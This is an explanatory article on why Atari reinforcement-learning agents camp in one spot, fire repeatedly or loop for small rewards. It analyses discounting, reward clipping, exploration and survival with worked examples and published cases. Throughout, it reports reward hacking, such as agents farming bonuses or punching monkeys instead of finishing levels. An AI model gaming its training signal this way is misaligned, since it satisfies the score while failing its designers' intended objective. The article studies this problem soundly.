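# Atari agents that stand still and shoot for points: why they do it, and whether penalising actions stops it

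## How an Atari agent learns from the score

Defazio and Graepel (2014), in *A Comparison of Learning Algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment*, trained an agent on the score of the Atari 2600 game Gopher and then watched recordings of its play. The agent moved to a fixed point to the right of its starting place and fired repeatedly from there. This seemed to work because the game's enemy follows very simple rules.

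In most of the games whose recordings Defazio and Graepel watched, the agents had learned a short pattern of movement with the fire button held down. How such play can count as success, and what a penalty on firing would have to change, depend on what the game and the agent send each other and which number the training increases.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

Most research of this kind uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues built on top of an Atari emulator (*The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012). The agent receives the screen, an image 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and sends back one of 18 actions. These are all the combinations of three horizontal joystick positions, three vertical positions, and a button that is either pressed or not (3 × 3 × 2). ALE then advances the game and returns the next screen and a reward, typically the change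 in score since the last step. Killing an enemy worth 100 points gives a reward of 100, and a step that scores no points gives 0.

An episode runs from a reset to the end of the game, or to a time limit if the researcher sets one. Bellemare and colleagues included the limit for a few games such as Tennis, where an agent could otherwise prolong the episode forever by never serving.

Half of the 18 actions press the fire button. The Farama Foundation's *Environments*, part of the current ALE documentation, lists one action that fires without moving the joystick and eight that fire while pushing it in some direction. So an agent can shoot all the time and still move, and code that checks only for the action called FIRE will miss the other eight. By default, most games offer a smaller set that leaves out the actions that do nothing in that game. Pressing the button doesn't always fire a shot.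 In Beam Rider, as Bellemare and colleagues point out, a press has no effect while an earlier shot is still in flight. A press doesn't lower the score unless the game itself deducts points for it.

In some games, scoring points takes very little skill. Bellemare and colleagues tested an agent that repeats one fixed action for the whole episode, and reported the best such action for each game. In Asterix it averaged 650 points, against 620 for a human beginner. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it averaged 160 against the beginner's 156. Both Seaquest scores are tiny compared with a professional player's reference score of about 42,055, which *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reprints. But an agent learning from scratch finds the first few hundred points long before the rest.

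### Return and the discount factor

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it observes. In most current agents the rule is a neural network; the Gopher agent had a much simpler linear function. Training looks for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ is the reward on the step after that, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number below 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ again.

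For example, over three steps an agent could stand still and fire for 20 points a step, 60 in total, or it could move to a better position for two steps and score 65 points on the third.

| | Rewards | Points | Return, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand and fire | 20, 20, 20 | 60 | 20 + 18 + 16.2 = 54.2 | 59.4 |
| Move, then score | 0, 0, 65 | 65 | 0 + 0 + 52.65 = 52.65 | 63.7 |

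Moving earns more points in both cases, but when γ is 0.9, standing still has the higher return. Even a perfect learner would therefore stand still.

Discount factors used in practice are closer to 1, but an Atari agent also acts many times a second. Defazio and Graepel used 0.993 with 12 actions per second. At that rate, a reward loses half its weight in about eight seconds, and a reward a minute away counts for about 0.6 per cent of its points. They also varied the factor on a handful of games and found no single best value, though values between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.9999 gave poor results.

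Researchers train the agent on a discounted sum but report the undiscounted sum of points in an episode. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) defend this mismatch on the grounds that agents trained on the discounted sum generally get higher undiscounted scores. They add that discounting discourages an agent from putting off scoring. This usually helps, but it may hurt in games where the large rewards come late.

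The learning itself goes by small corrections. A common kind of agent keeps, for each action it could take in a given situation, an estimate of the return that will follow. After every step it compares the old estimate with what it has just found out:

error = r + γ·(best estimate for the next situation) − (old estimate)

The agent then adjusts its old estimate slightly to narrow the gap. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but some of the time, commonly 5 per cent, it takes a random one so that it keeps trying different actions. The score affects this procedure only through the reward, r. The manual, the levels and the story matter only where the game's programmers attached points to them.

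### Clipping, frame skipping and sticky actions

Several settings affect how the agent interacts with the emulator, and papers tend to mention them in an appendix. Three of them are directly relevant to agents that stand still and shoot.

Reward clipping limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1 before the agent learns from it. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the Deep Q-Network (DQN), the first widely copied Atari agent with a neural network. The scale of scores varies enormously between games, and clipping let the team use the same learning rate for every game. They acknowledged that it also prevents the agent from telling a large reward from a small one. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) gives the example of rewards of 1 and 1,000, which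 are identical after clipping, and lists three popular software libraries that clip rewards by default. Clipping can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

Mnih and colleagues replaced each reward with its sign, so every positive reward became 1 and every negative reward became −1. Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 gives the same result for game scores, which are whole numbers, but not for fractions. If a researcher adds a penalty of 0.01 for firing, clipping leaves it at −0.01, but the sign rule changes it to −1, which is as large as any reward in the game.

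Some recent agents don't clip rewards. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, instead compress the agent's value estimates with a function based on the square root. A value of 1 becomes about 0.4 and a value of 1,000 becomes a little over 30, so larger rewards still count for more.

Frame skipping repeats each chosen action for several frames. The console draws 60 frames a second, so with the now usual skip of 4 the agent decides 15 times a second. Each decision to fire holds the button down for four frames, so counting decisions gives a different total from counting frames. Mnih and colleagues found that a skip of 4 made the lasers in Space Invaders invisible to the agent because of the timing of their blinking.

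With sticky actions, the emulator has a 0.25 probability on each frame of ignoring the agent's new choice and repeating the previous action. Machado and colleagues introduced this because the Atari 2600 has no randomness. The same button presses always produce the same game, so a program can score well by memorising a sequence, without using what is on the screen. They demonstrated this with the Brute, a program that does more or less that. In Space Invaders, the Brute averaged 1,432 points without sticky actions and 148 with them, while DQN went from 673 to 687. The value of 0.25 comes from tests with people and, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, was the highest at which they noticed no lag.

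Sticky actions disrupt long memorised sequences, but they mostly can't break up mindless firing. If the last action was fire and the agent chooses fire again, the console receives fire whether or not the previous action is repeated. Sticky actions also complicate a penalty, because the action the agent chose and the action the console executed can differ for a frame or more, and the designer has to decide which one to penalise.

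Frame skip and sticky actions vary between versions of the same game. In the Farama Foundation's naming scheme, environments ending in "v5" have a frame skip of 4 and a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action (sticky actions), while those ending in "NoFrameskip-v4" have neither. Two results on Gopher may therefore come from rather different tasks.

### Reward hacking, camping and farming

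The training reward is the number that training maximises, which here is usually the change in game score. The intended objective is what the designer wanted from the agent, and the training reward may not measure it. An agent is reward hacking when it earns a high training reward in a way that fails the intended objective.

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game outside the Atari collection. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They wanted an agent that finished the race and assumed that the score would reflect this, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. Their agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and hitting other boats. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. According to DeepMind (2020), rewarding the agent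 for hitting targets changed the optimal policy, the one with the highest return, so that circling became the best way to earn reward. If that is right, longer training or a better learning algorithm would only have made the agent better at circling.

The boat was running a farming loop, a repeated circuit that collects the same small reward each time. An agent in a farming loop may travel a good distance on each round. A camping policy keeps the agent in one small area, where it fires or repeats one attack for points, as the Gopher agent did. A penalty for staying in one place might therefore make a camping agent move but have no effect on the boat. A play-through policy is the opposite of both, because the agent pursues what the game's designer intended, such as finishing levels.

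In shooting games, "camping" is players' slang for finding a good position and waiting there for opponents to come into view. Many players regard it as close to cheating. In online role-playing games, it also means waiting where monsters keep appearing and killing them as they arrive, which is closer to what an Atari agent does. The complaint applies less to the agent because no other player suffers, and in a game that offers only points, camping may simply be good play. Whether it is reward hacking depends on the intended objective.

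Researchers have known for years that the score can be misleading. Machado and colleagues note that in some games an agent can maximise its score by "getting stuck" in a loop of small rewards and ignoring what people would consider the main goal. They still used the score because other researchers did.

### What Atari scores look like now

Papers usually convert game scores to a scale on which 0 is random play and 1 is a fixed human reference. DQN passed the human level in 29 of 49 games, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), and had more trouble in games where the reward comes long after the action that earned it. Later agents perform much better with far less practice. Castro notes that some now reach superhuman performance after just under two hours of game time, and that many researchers consider the benchmark nearly used up.

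"Superhuman" here usually means better than a reference player who scores far below the human world records. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) gives those records a median of about 44 on a scale where the reference player scores 1. A few games also remain hard for agents by any measure. On ten games that researchers chose for their difficulty, Lintunen and Machado's new agent scored 0.65, averaged over the middle half of its results. In Pitfall!, neither it nor any of the agents they compared it with got a positive score.

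Castro thinks ALE has become more useful for finding out how agents learn than for ranking them, and researchers studying camping use it for the same purpose. Others use it to test new kinds of player. In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) gave 20 of the games to general-purpose models that take in images and text. For 16 of those games, they could also test agents trained specifically for each game, and these agents came first in 14. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues built a robot that works a real joystick and learns while the game runs.

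These figures don't show how an agent got its points. The human reference for Gopher is 2,412.5, and an agent that earns that many points by staying in one spot and holding the button down gets a 1, the same as an agent that earns them by playing the whole game. Defazio and Graepel learned what their agent was doing by watching the videos.

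## Games in which agents were seen to camp or loop

In Gopher, a farmer guards carrots against a gopher that tunnels up to steal them. The joystick moves the farmer left and right, and the button swings a shovel. Defazio and Graepel watched an agent walk to a fixed point and press the button over and over. It was digging, not shooting, since ALE calls the button "fire" whatever it does in a particular game.

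There are few published descriptions of Atari agents that stand still and shoot for points, and they differ a good deal in how much the agent moved and how people discovered the behaviour.

### Simple agents with the button held down

The Gopher agent was an actor-critic, in which an actor chooses the action and a critic estimates the return that will follow. Both were linear functions that added up weighted features of a coarse picture of the screen (14 by 16 blocks in eight colours).

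In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, rescues divers and has to surface periodically for air. Defazio and Graepel describe agents that learned by SARSA, a method that updates the value of each action using the action the agent actually takes next. Most of the time, these agents held down the fire button and alternated between down-left and down-right. The sideways movements roughly cancel out, so the submarine sinks to the bottom of the screen, which is the safest place. Turning back and forth presumably also lets it shoot in both directions. But the submarine can't surface while doing this, so the agent loses a life when the oxygen runs out, if nothing hits the submarine first.

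One agent was trained to shorten the expected time to the next reward instead of maximising the return. It stayed near the top of the screen, where more points are available. It took more risks, but its scores were not much lower.

Krull follows the plot of a fantasy film in which a prince fights and rides through a series of scenes to free his bride from a fortress. The agents got a very high score just by jumping repeatedly.

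These observations come from watching videos of "a number of games". Defazio and Graepel don't say how many, or how much of an episode the agents spent in one place. The closest they come to a count is saying that the Seaquest pattern appeared "most of the time". Scores often varied by 50 per cent in either direction between runs with identical settings, so a recording of one run is weak evidence of how an agent would behave in another.

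The agents were also weak by today's standards, and sometimes failed to learn even to move to a good spot and stay there. In the spaceship game Zaxxon, the player dies after ten seconds with no points unless the ship moves from the left of the screen to the centre. Every algorithm tested had some runs in which it never learned to do this, or learned it and later lost it.

### Players that ignore the screen

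The clearest case of an agent standing still and shooting is in Centipede, where the player moves a small gun around the bottom of the screen and shoots at a centipede winding down through a field of mushrooms. In *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018) evolved programs to play the game instead of training neural networks. They began with a random program, made nine altered copies, let each copy play, and replaced the original with any copy that scored at least as well. They repeated this until they had tested 10,000 programs.

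The resulting programs are short enough to read. One from early in the Centipede run had a single working output, down-left-and-fire, and used no input from the screen. It pressed that combination on every frame, so the gun moved to the bottom left corner, which most enemies don't reach, and stayed there firing. Later programs dodged when an enemy came close, but most then went back to the old routine.

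With a video, one might wonder whether the agent was reacting to something too subtle to notice. Here the program itself rules that out.

Firing from a corner also works fairly well in Centipede. Holding up-right-and-fire for the whole game earns 12,890 points, while a professional human tester scored 11,963. The five deep networks in Wilson and colleagues' comparison scored between 1,997 and 4,881. Test conditions differed, so these scores are only roughly comparable, but those networks would probably have scored higher by camping.

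Kung-Fu Master is harder to classify, because the repetitive strategy may just be a good way to play it. The player fights through a building full of attackers, and the best evolved program mostly repeated a crouching punch, moving sideways at times, which helped it avoid blows. It averaged 57,400 points over five evolutionary runs, against 22,736 for the human tester and 40,835 for the best deep network in the comparison. One of the researchers tried the strategy by hand, scored better than with normal play, and now attacks only with crouching punches. The team still found the simplicity of such programs "disconcerting", because the programs didn't seem to have learned about the game.

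In Boxing, the same evolutionary method produced a program that reacted constantly to the screen instead of repeating one move. The program followed its opponent around the ring and trapped it against the ropes.

Some earlier agents played without seeing the game. In *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014) evolved neural networks for 61 games and gave some of them a fixed stream of random noise instead of the screen. Sticky actions were not yet in use, and they wanted to know how far a network could get by memorising a sequence of moves. According to Wilson and colleagues, the networks given noise did best in 7 of the 61 games, and those given raw pixels did best in 5.

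One of the networks that received pixels learned to play Asteroids, a game in which the player is meant to fly a spaceship through a field of drifting rocks and shoot them. The network never used the ship's engine, so it stayed at the centre of the screen, where the ship starts. The team considered the policy effective, but its scores were low. *Hybrid Self-Attention NEAT* (2021) lists 1,694 points for this method on Asteroids, 1,014 for random play and 13,157 for an expert human.

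### Endless loops

Hausknecht and colleagues also found three games in which an evolved player could keep scoring forever. Only their limit of 50,000 frames, about 14 minutes, kept the scores finite.

In Gopher, the agent lost all but one of its carrots, then defended the last one with reactions so fast that a human could hardly keep them up for long. This is an infinite loop, but it's hard to see it as a failure because defending carrots is the point of the game.

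In Elevator Action, a spy collects secret documents from a building and tries to escape. The evolved player repeated a series of timed jumps and ducks that dodged bullets and defeated enemies. Sometimes a bullet touched the spy and the death animation began, but the spy didn't die, which may be a bug in the game.

In the Krull loop, the player survived the "Widow of the Web" and received an extra life, lost that life crossing a desert on horseback, and returned to the web to earn another. Most Atari games award extra lives at rising score thresholds, which makes such a cycle harder to sustain.

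Five years later, Toromanoff and colleagues found loops in much stronger agents. They trained Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, and their own extension of it, Rainbow-IQN. Each agent trained on 200 million frames of a game, about 39 days of play. In some games, the agent soon found a loop that gave a small, steady reward, and it repeated that loop for the rest of its training.

In Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car through a series of mazes, robbing banks and avoiding the police. Bonuses reappear when the car changes level. The agent learned this and took the same bonus again and again until time ran out, so its final score was poor. An episode could last up to 100 hours. It ended sooner if the agent lost its last life or went five minutes without a reward, but the five-minute rule doesn't stop an agent that keeps collecting the same bonus.

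They report "a very similar behaviour" in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham, but don't describe what the agents did. Tutankham is the most relevant of these because the player explores a tomb with a gun, though it is unclear whether the agent was repeatedly shooting the same creatures or collecting the same treasure.

Three different kinds of learner have camped or looped in Krull, and two kinds have done so in each of Gopher and Elevator Action. This is evidence that the behaviour comes from something about these games rather than from a quirk of one algorithm.

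### Punching monkeys in Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb from the bottom floor to the top to rescue her child from monkeys. She can punch monkeys in her way, and each punch that lands earns points.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys. They trained two kinds of agent for 20 million frames with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard trial-and-error method for training neural networks, and averaged three runs of each. One was an ordinary deep network that learned from the screen. The other received a list of objects, with their positions and the distances between them, and the researchers could convert its policy into a decision tree to see why it chose each action.

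Both kinds of agent reached fairly high scores without completing the level, because punching monkeys on the bottom floor earned more than climbing to the top. When the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the young kangaroo, the object-based agent completed the level every time.

This is better evidence than most because Delfosse and colleagues measured both the agent's score and whether it finished the level. It also agrees with Toromanoff and colleagues, whose agents collected easy rewards on the first level of Kangaroo and never tried to reach the next. It doesn't show that the mother kangaroo stood still, because an agent that walked up and down the bottom floor looking for monkeys could get the same result.

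### Unaimed fire in Space Invaders

In Space Invaders, the player's ship can only move left and right along the bottom of the screen, and the whole task is to shoot rows of descending aliens before they land. An agent that fires constantly is not necessarily failing, so when looking for camping it is more useful to check whether the agent aims.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, using an agent trained by A3C, an actor-critic method in which many copies of the agent play at once. From videos of the trained agent, they couldn't tell whether it was targeting individual aliens or "spraying" shots at dense groups.

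They therefore made saliency maps, which show which parts of the screen affect the agent's decisions. They blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the network's output changed. If blurring an alien changes the agent's preferences among its actions a lot, the agent was using that alien to decide. The maps showed that the finished agent was aiming. The actor's map highlighted a particular alien, and the critic's map highlighted the same alien just before the shot landed, as the critic predicted the reward.

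The team saved copies of the agent every ten million frames during training, which ran for 40 million frames. The maps suggest that half-trained agents fired upwards without a target. These agents paid attention mostly to the shield above their own ship, which helps them stay alive. With more training they began to aim, even at the valuable ship that crosses the top of the screen.

At least one form of mindless shooting disappeared with more of the same training, without a penalty. Stopping the experiment halfway might have led someone to conclude that the score rewards spraying and to start designing a remedy. But this is one game and one algorithm, and the researchers inferred the lack of aim from the maps without counting hits and misses. They also don't report whether the half-trained ship stayed in one place, so it may not have been camping.

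### How many cases are really stationary

The table sorts the Atari cases by how much the agent moved once it had settled into its routine.

| Movement | Game | What the agent did | Reported by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Gopher | Went to one spot and pressed the button repeatedly | Defazio and Graepel | Video |
| Stationary | Centipede | Sat in the corner and fired on every frame | Wilson and colleagues | The program itself |
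| Stationary | Asteroids | Stayed at the centre and never used the engine | Hausknecht and colleagues | Video |
| Nearly stationary | Seaquest | Held fire, alternating two diagonal moves | Defazio and Graepel | Video |
| Nearly stationary | Krull | Jumped repeatedly | Defazio and Graepel | Video |
| Nearly stationary | Kung-Fu Master | Crouched and punched, with some sideways movement | Wilson and colleagues | The program itself |
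| Nearly stationary | Elevator Action | Repeated timed jumps and ducks | Hausknecht and colleagues | Video |
| Confined to one floor | Kangaroo | Punched monkeys on the bottom floor | Delfosse and colleagues | Level completion, decision tree |
| Moving loop | Bank Heist | Collected the same bonus after each change of level | Toromanoff and colleagues | Remark in the paper |
| Moving loop | Krull | Won and lost the same extra life | Hausknecht and colleagues | Video |
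| Moving loop | Gopher | Defended the last carrot indefinitely | Hausknecht and colleagues | Video |
| Loop, movement not described | Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull, Tutankham | Collected small rewards repeatedly | Toromanoff and colleagues | Remark in the paper |
| Not reported | Space Invaders | Fired without aiming when half-trained | Greydanus and colleagues | Saliency maps |

The agent stays still in only three cases, and in one of them, Gopher, it uses a shovel instead of shooting. None of the three agents was a deep network trained in the usual way. The Gopher agent was linear, the Centipede program came from early in an evolutionary search, and the Asteroids agent came from a method that scored little better than random play on that game.

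For most of the rest, the evidence is a sentence or two about what somebody saw. None of these reports includes the share of an episode the agent spent in one area, the number of shots it fired, or the number of separately trained agents that behaved the same way. The reports show that camping and farming happen in Atari games, but not how common either is.

### Recent collections and stronger agents

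*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the newest large collection of such stories, adds little on Atari. It collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, most of them newly written by the researchers involved. Its chapter on reward hacking includes no Atari shooting games. The chapter retells the CoastRunners story but mistakenly describes CoastRunners as an Atari game.

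The examples most like camping in that chapter come from other games. NetHack is a dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom and carry it back to the surface. In a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring agents "camped" on the early levels and killed monsters for points. In StarCraft II, a strategy game, agents received reward for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again, instead of destroying the units when they could.

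Newer agents may still camp, even though this collection includes no Atari shooters. Dharna and colleagues were looking for surprising behaviour, and an Atari agent that holds down the fire button would hardly have been surprising by 2026.

*Agent57* (2020) introduced an agent of the same name that beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the usual Atari set. On Seaquest it averaged 999,998 points, according to *Hybrid Self-Attention NEAT*. It is hard to see how a submarine could get near that score without surfacing for air, so Agent57 must have learned far more than two diagonal moves at the bottom of the sea.

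It is harder to tell from other scores how an agent played. Agent57 averaged 150,855 points on Asteroids, roughly 89 times the score of the method that produced the motionless ship. Toromanoff and colleagues report that Rainbow-IQN could keep an Asteroids game going indefinitely in all five of its training runs, while Rainbow failed to do so in any. Both Agent57 and Rainbow-IQN could have achieved these results either by flying skilfully between the rocks or by finding a good place to sit and shoot. On Space Invaders, Agent57 scored 48,681 points, nearly 30 times the human tester's 1,652, and it could also have done this in more than one way. Agent57's developers published an example video for each of the 57 games, which is a starting point for finding out how it played.

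## Finding out why camping pays

Two research teams trained Seaquest agents that never brought the submarine up for air, and they explained it differently. Defazio and Graepel blamed poor exploration. Surfacing and diving again takes a long sequence of correct moves, which their agents' occasional random actions never produced, so the agents never learned what surfacing was worth. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, traced the behaviour to the training reward. They had hidden the end of the game from the agent and replaced it with a small penalty. Staying down gave the agent more time to shoot, and the extra shooting made up for the penalty.

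Poor search probably doesn't explain the second case. The agent began by imitating seven games played by a human expert, who averaged 74,374 points and must have surfaced many times. It still scored only about 500, while a similar agent trained on the real score reached 12,400.

The two causes need different fixes. If camping is the best policy under the training reward, more training won't help, and the designer has to change the reward, the discount factor or the game. If a better policy exists under the same reward and the agent never found it, the reward may be fine. Watching the agent doesn't reveal which cause applies, because the submarine stays at the bottom and shoots in both cases.

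### A worked example

Suppose a shooting game offers two ways to play. A camper stays in one spot, fires on every step and scores a 100-point hit once every 20 steps on average. A play-through policy crosses the level and earns 5,000 points at the end of every 200 steps, with nothing in between.

Playing through earns 25 points per step, while camping earns 5. Clipping reduces the 100-point and 5,000-point rewards to 1 each, so camping then earns 0.05 per step, ten times the 0.005 from playing through.

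The agent maximises the discounted return, so the delay matters too. The camper's expected return is its average reward per step divided by (1 − γ). For the play-through, with a reward R at the end of each level, it is

R·γ²⁰⁰ + R·γ⁴⁰⁰ + … = R·γ²⁰⁰ / (1 − γ²⁰⁰)

When γ is 0.99, γ²⁰⁰ is about 0.134. The clipped return of the play-through is therefore 0.134 / 0.866 ≈ 0.155, and the camper's is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5.0.

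| Discount factor | Camper, clipped | Play-through, clipped | Camper, unclipped | Play-through, unclipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 2.5 | 0.018 | 250 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 5.0 | 0.155 | 500 | 774 |
| 0.999 | 50 | 4.5 | 5,000 | about 22,600 |

With clipping, the camper has the higher return in every row. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 narrows its lead from a factor of 32 to 11, but no discount factor can bring it below 10, the ratio of the rewards per step. A penalty per shot would have to cancel nearly all of the camper's reward to close a gap that large.

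Without clipping, the result depends on the discount factor, which sets how far ahead the agent looks. The play-through has the higher return at 0.99, but camping does once the factor falls slightly below 0.987. The length of the level also matters. If a level took 400 steps and gave 10,000 points, the play-through would still average 25 points per step, but its return at 0.99 would drop to about 183, well below the camper's 500.

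This game is harsher than most real ones, where a player usually scores something on the way through a level. But under clipping, the size of those rewards makes no difference. An agent playing through the level would need to score about ten times in every 200 steps to match the camper, whether each hit was worth 10 points or 1,000.

### Clipping and discounting in real games

Bowling is the clearest real example of reward clipping changing the best policy. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) describes a version with a single throw, in which the reward is the number of pins that fall. The best policy would normally aim for all ten pins, but clipping makes any policy that hits at least one pin optimal.

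In the full game, a good throw can even lower the agent's total reward. Toromanoff and colleagues report that their agent learned to avoid strikes and spares. They say a perfect run of strikes brings a single reward of 300, which clipping cuts to 1, so the agent earns more by knocking the pins down one by one.

The scores fit this explanation. In Pohlen and colleagues' comparison, Rainbow averaged 30 points at Bowling, slightly less than random play (35) and far less than an average human (161). Their own agent learned from unclipped rewards and averaged 216. It also had human demonstrations and a higher discount factor, so clipping may not account for the whole difference.

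*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that clipping makes an agent maximise how often it gets rewards instead of their total. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and eating a pellet far less, but the paper's agent with clipped rewards treated ghosts as no more valuable than pellets. A version that learned from the full rewards hunted the ghosts and scored higher. More experience wouldn't have taught the first agent the difference, which is why Castro describes clipped rewards as partially observable.

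In Time Pilot, another shooting game, clipping had the opposite effect on the score. The agent with clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and ignored the mothership. The agent with full rewards quickly shot the mothership to reach the next level. That looks more like proper play, but this agent scored less in the long run. So an agent that shoots indiscriminately may earn more points than one that advances.

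Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the Time Pilot result partly to the discount factor. Both agents used 0.99, which they estimate limits an agent to rewards within "a dozen or so seconds". The mothership brought many points soon, while any disadvantage of advancing came later.

According to Pohlen and colleagues, most Atari agents have used a discount factor of 0.99 because it used to be the highest value at which training was stable in every game. They put its effective horizon at 100 steps, compared with 1,000 for the 0.999 they managed to use. At 15 decisions a second, those horizons are about 7 and 67 seconds.

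The horizon in seconds also depends on the frame skip. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), the Atari agents have an effective frame skip of 16, so 100 steps would cover about 27 seconds. These agents are still trained to increase clipped rewards, while the paper reports unclipped scores.

### When the agent never finds anything better

An agent may also camp even when a better policy exists under the same reward. Most agents explore by occasionally taking random actions, which *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) calls dithering. This works when one unusual action is enough to reveal something better, but it works badly when the agent has to take many in a row before it learns anything.

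In DeepSea, a standard test of this, the agent chooses between two actions at every step, and only one sequence of H actions leads to the reward. According to *Delightful Exploration* (2026), an agent that explores by occasional random actions needs at least on the order of 2ᴴ episodes to find that sequence. For 20 actions, that is about a million episodes.

Surfacing in Seaquest doesn't require one exact sequence, but an agent is still unlikely to do it by chance. Suppose it took only ten upward moves in a row, and the agent currently rated going down as better. A third of the 18 actions push the joystick up, so an agent that acts at random 5 per cent of the time goes up on one step in 60. The chance of ten such steps in a row is about 1 in 600 quadrillion. The upward moves could be spread out, but the agent would keep steering back down between them.

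Defazio and Graepel found that exploration in Space Invaders very rarely took the ship from one end of the screen to the other. They also tried making each random action in Seaquest last for up to six steps. Actions lasting two steps sometimes raised the score, by an amount close to the noise, and longer ones mostly lowered it.

Meanwhile, the camper's rewards come early. In the invented game, an agent that presses buttons at random near its starting place will probably hit something within seconds, which raises its estimate for firing there. From then on it fires most of the time. It misses some hits whenever it walks away, and the 5,000 points have never affected any of its estimates.

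Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane up a river, has a similar trap. Shooting a fuel container gives points at once, but collecting it lets the plane fly for longer. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, agents at the time didn't learn the value of fuel and died quickly.

Deaths that come long after their cause are also hard to learn from. In Zaxxon, a player survives for ten seconds on the left of the screen, which is 120 actions at Defazio and Graepel's rate. The agent has to work out which of those actions mattered, and a single random move towards the centre won't save it. Discounting is a smaller obstacle, since with their factor of 0.993 an event ten seconds away keeps about 43 per cent of its weight.

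Whether exploration fails depends on the agent as well as the game. Pohlen and colleagues count Seaquest among the games that random actions can explore efficiently, and their agent did at least as well there without human demonstrations as with them. It used a deep network and 128 copies playing at once, with different rates of random action. Defazio and Graepel used a linear function and one copy of the game, so the failure they report is weak evidence about what a modern agent would miss.

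### Staying alive

Staying in one spot can also help an agent score because the spot is safe. The bottom of the sea in Seaquest and the corner in Centipede are both away from most enemies, and an agent that survives can keep scoring.

In the invented game, suppose the camper never dies, while some crossings kill the player and end the game before the 5,000 points arrive. With unclipped rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, camping has the higher return once more than about 32 per cent of crossings are fatal. If half are fatal, the play-through's return falls from 774 to about 359, while the camper's is 500. In that case, camping is the better choice by the standard of the agent's training reward, rather than excessive caution.

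Training settings can make losing a life worse for the agent than it is in the game. Pohlen and colleagues note that most researchers end a training episode when the agent loses a life, which makes the agent avoid risks because it can earn no further reward after that. A human with three lives can give one up to see what lies ahead, but an agent trained this way learns as if it had only one.

In the extreme case, the safest policy is to do nothing. Random play in Pitfall! and Tennis brings far more negative reward than positive, and Toromanoff and colleagues say that agents in these games effectively learn not to act. In Tennis, for example, they don't serve. Ibarz and colleagues saw something similar in Montezuma's Revenge when a person supplied the feedback. The game's score doesn't punish deaths, but the person marked them as bad, and the agent became passive.

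Danger can also limit exploration. An agent that has not yet learned to dodge will die on its first trips away from a safe spot. It then lowers its estimate of the value of leaving and makes fewer trips, which gives it fewer chances to learn to dodge. It may never become skilled enough to make leaving worthwhile.

### Rewards for getting close

In the invented game, the camper shoots enemies that may have nothing to do with finishing the level. But an agent can also get stuck on a reward for making progress. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how this happens in an environment with three states.

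The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. When it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. There it can stay or move to the goal, which gives a large reward M and leads back to the common state. The best policy is always to move on.

Now suppose that the training reward is wrong in one respect and gives a positive reward p in the intermediate state. If the agent maximises its average reward per step, staying there forever is the best policy whenever

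p > εM / (1 + ε)

With ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000, the threshold is 9.9, so a reward of 10, just 1% of the reward for reaching the goal, is enough to make an agent stay. An agent that stays collects 10 on every step, while one that keeps moving reaches the goal about once in 102 steps and averages 9.9 per step. Under the true reward, the agent that stays loses 1 point per step, while the one that keeps moving gains about 9.8.

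Their main theorem concerns a training reward that mixes the true reward with value, which is how much future reward a state leads to compared with the average. An intermediate state has a high value because the goal is next. However small the share of value, the best policy under the mixed reward earns −1 per step, the worst possible result, if M is large enough and ε small enough. For a share of at least 10 per cent, the proof works when ε is below 1/30 and M is above 900.

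The theorem covers only this three-state example and assumes that the agent maximises its long-run average reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold for p rises from about 10 to about 20, because the goal is only one step away from the intermediate state and so loses little weight. Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of a blend is probably too strict for real settings. They expect similar trouble wherever states with high rewards are hard to revisit and the agent can easily return to a state on the way to them. The inequality applies whether a game's programmer chose the reward or a network learned it.

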